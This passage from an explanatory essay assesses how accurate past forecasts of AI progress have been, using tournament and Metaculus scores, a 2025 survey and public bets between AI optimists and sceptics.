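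The MATH result is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because Google published it on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have seemed too optimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for another forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which used software without this limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Google reached that score four years earlier.

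One commenter thought the forecasters should have noticed how few people had tried to do well on MATH. Scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had gone from 7% to 49% within a year of its release. A low score on a new test may mean the test is hard or nobody has worked on it yet, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for a sudden jump.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

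| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast was close to Christiano's 8% and scored 1.9 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast.

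Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

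Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

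The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on human extinction to trust. But accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, and the people most worried about AI were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as everyone else.

### Metaculus's own AI questions

Metaculus analysed its record on AI after critics called its forecasts little better than chance. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, the community's forecast scored 0.207. A version that gives more weight to users with good records, and pushes the result further from 50%, scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

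The critics' figure was 0.237, but it came from a smaller set of questions. Metaculus argues that a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have scored 0.207, its own figure, because a forecaster who correctly gives events a 60% chance will average 0.24 on them. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence against the charge that the forecasts were guesses, but 64 questions are too few to show that they were well calibrated.

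Users did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The score for these averages the Brier scores of every possible question of the form "will the answer be below this value?". The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who thought every allowed value equally likely. The weighted version did slightly worse than the plain one here. A Metaculus employee explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that pushing the forecasts further made this worse. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* also found overconfidence on one set of questions, with surprises in both directions.

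These scores average a forecast's accuracy over the whole time a question was open, including the last weeks, when the answer may be almost public. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the record by the start of 2025. The final community forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%, but a forecast made at the end of 2024 required little foresight. Including such late forecasts in the average can make a community look better at predicting AI several years ahead than it is.

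Comparing Metaculus with other forecasters is also difficult. The Claude models in Li and colleagues' study had better Brier scores than 0.207, but they answered different questions, which covered many subjects.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about the coming year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

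| Question | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
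| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did far better on benchmarks than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2022. Their predictions were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but were not significantly more or less accurate.

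The respondents' largest error was on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By December, the three companies' revenue was nearer $6.4 billion a year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Together these forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, although three related decisions by one company are very little evidence. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score the forecast for it.

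Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark and had predicted revenue of $17 billion. She forecast that in 2026 the longest software task AI could complete half the time would be one that takes a person 24 hours. By early March that already seemed too low to her, she writes in the blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

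A broader panel of experts had lower expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late-2025 survey that asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

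That conclusion fits the results from MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, but this example is weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

Some well-known predictions cannot be scored this way because they were made without probabilities. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades ten predictions that the same publication made in 2025, and counts two hits, three misses and five "partials". A reader cannot tell whether a miss was a confident mistake or a long shot, and the people who made the predictions also graded them.

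### The moving dates for general AI

Metaculus's most quoted AI forecasts have no score yet because the questions are still open. One is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The other, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter conditions. The community's median dates have moved as follows, with the figure for March 2026 from Longterm Wiki, which stores copies of such pages:

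| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The forecast date for general AI moved two and a half years closer over the last year, but it has hardly changed since the earliest figure. Neither comparison shows whether any of the forecasts was good. A move to an earlier date may correct a mistake or introduce a new one, and we can't tell which until the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months, and the same uncertainty applies to their revisions.

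A median can also stay still while opinions change a great deal. In July 2025 Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, a 50% chance by May 2027 and a 75% chance by May 2030. If they had since learned only that it did not arrive by the end of 2025, ruling out the earlier dates should have moved their median to about the second half of 2028. The latest median on Metaculus' list of questions is September 2027. Forecasters have therefore become more optimistic about the pace of progress, even though their median date is four months later.

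It is too early to score even the part of the forecast that has already passed and mark the community down slightly for the 25%. Under the question's rules, the date that counts is when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, so judges could decide in 2027 that a system from 2025 had qualified.

The date also depends heavily on the conditions for "weakly general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question, requires a single system that can do four things:

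- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

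The system must also be able to discuss what it is doing, so nobody can qualify by joining four separate programs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest condition because it is the only adversarial one. The judges try to expose the machine and can adapt to whatever it does.

A model can therefore become much better at research or programming without bringing the date closer. No company earns much by teaching a model to pass for human or to play an old video game, and companies usually train their models to say that they are AI. The early version also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet has probably broken. Developers can settle the question with a credible statement that their system meets the conditions. If others dispute the statement, the question's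 author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting whether anyone will bother to make such a statement and how those three people would vote.

Different definitions of AGI give very different forecast dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration on such questions.

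### Whether money makes forecasts better

If stakes make people more careful, forecasters who can win money should do better than those who cannot. The closest thing to a test on AI questions is from the summer of 2022, when several groups forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. Hypermind offered cash, Metaculus offered only points, and the persuasion tournament offered small payments for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks Metaculus first and Hypermind last, even though Hypermind's forecasters also had about a month longer to gather information. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt checked it that July, and GPT-4 reached 86.4%.

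This is poor evidence that money makes forecasts worse. It covers only two benchmarks, and Hypermind did reasonably well on one of them. The tournament's questions were about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts partly by whether Metaculus users later agreed with them. One person who took part in both paid contests thought that Hypermind attracted less informed forecasters and had an awkward form for entering ranges. They also skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did. Any of these differences could have affected the scores more than the prizes did.

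Experts Steinhardt had spoken to informally had badly underestimated AI progress, but the tournament's AI experts did fairly well. He attributes the difference partly to who chose to take part and partly to effort, since the tournament's experts had to write down numbers and could earn a little by being right. If so, even a small reward may help by making people think before they answer, but we can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing down numbers in this comparison.

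Large studies of real-money exchanges do not show how stakes affect forecasts of AI progress. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's customers overpay for "yes", which shows that having money at stake does not remove every bias. But most of the trading on Kalshi is on sport, so the finding is weak evidence about contracts on AI. The Intrade markets that Page and Clemen studied are much older than any of these benchmarks. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to ask similar people the same AI questions on the same day and choose at random which of them to pay.

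### Who has won the public bets

Public bets on AI are far fewer than scored forecasts, and most of the best-known ones are still open.

| Bet | Who expected more from AI | How that side has done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levy and McCarthy, 1968 | McCarthy | Lost in 1978 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, 2022 | The two people who accepted it | Won when Barnett and Besiroglu conceded |
| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | Alexander | Won in 2025 |
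| Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002 | Kurzweil | Open until 2029 |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | Barnett | Open until 2029, ahead so far |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Brundage | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Moll and MacAskill's sides, 2026 | MacAskill's side | Open until the end of 2033 |

Optimists have won every bet settled since 2022, but the timing of settlements favours them. If the bet is that AI will do something by a certain date, the optimist wins as soon as AI does it, while the sceptic has to wait for the deadline. Suppose people make twenty such bets with ten-year deadlines, and each side will eventually win ten. If the optimists' wins come at a steady rate, after five years they will have won about five and the sceptics none.

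The choice of subject matters just as much. Barnett and Besiroglu lost because of mathematics tests. If they had bet only on Tesla's self-driving cars or the dishwashing robot, they would have won at the first deadline, in January 2026, with the same general view of AI. Opponents also look for each other's weakest claims. If someone's probabilities on ten subjects are right on average but typically miss by 10 points in either direction, the worst underestimate would be about 15 points too low. If an opponent could find that one and bet on it, losing the bet would be poor evidence about the other nine.

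Missed deadlines help correct a record based only on settled bets, because many confident forecasts never become bets. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, but he lost no money because he never accepted Marcus's offer to bet. A list of settled bets also leaves out sceptical predictions that failed without anyone having bet on them.

One bet that a sceptic looks certain to lose is about business, not test scores. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set a deadline of the end of 2026. This Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not Gary Marcus. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against the trader's $25,000, so he breaks even at a probability of 16.7%. At least two of three things must happen for him to win:

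- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter

Remmelt first put his chance of winning at about a quarter, for an expected gain of $2,500. The trader put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, for an expected gain of $3,800 on his own side. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which turned his expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet. By December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning at a combined rate of $30.4 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. One month's earnings at that rate, about $2.5 billion, exceed OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly thresholds combined.

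Losing the bet will not show that Remmelt was wrong about the AI market. He thought a crash was likely by 2029, not 2026, and he expected investors to pull out while most customers kept paying, but the bet depends on what customers pay. He had proposed measures of investment, such as the number of venture capital deals, but the trader worried that interest rates or tariffs could move those without any change in AI. The revenue thresholds were a compromise, which Remmelt accepted partly because he was asking for long odds. He also saw the bet as a hedge, since he planned to spend any winnings on organising against AI companies once a crash had weakened them.

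Sceptics who lose bets on benchmarks may still be right about the economy. Epoch AI notes that people who expect equally fast progress on tests can disagree by decades about when machines will replace human workers, because they disagree about what the tests measure. The revenue figures for 2025 are evidence against the view that AI improves on tests without becoming more useful, since they were about twice what even a very optimistic group of forecasters expected. But $30.4 billion in revenue is roughly a thousandth of America's yearly output, and a company can multiply its revenue for several years before economists see much effect on growth or jobs.

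People have only begun to bet on those effects. In the discussion of Remmelt and Marcus' bet, Vasco Grilo, who has a standing offer to bet against short timelines, found an opponent who expected AI to put many Americans out of work. Grilo would pay $2,000 if US unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027, twice its 2024 level, and collect $1,000 if it did not. The opponent breaks even if the chance of unemployment that high is one in three. As with the conditions in deBoer's offer, a recession unrelated to AI could push unemployment past the threshold.
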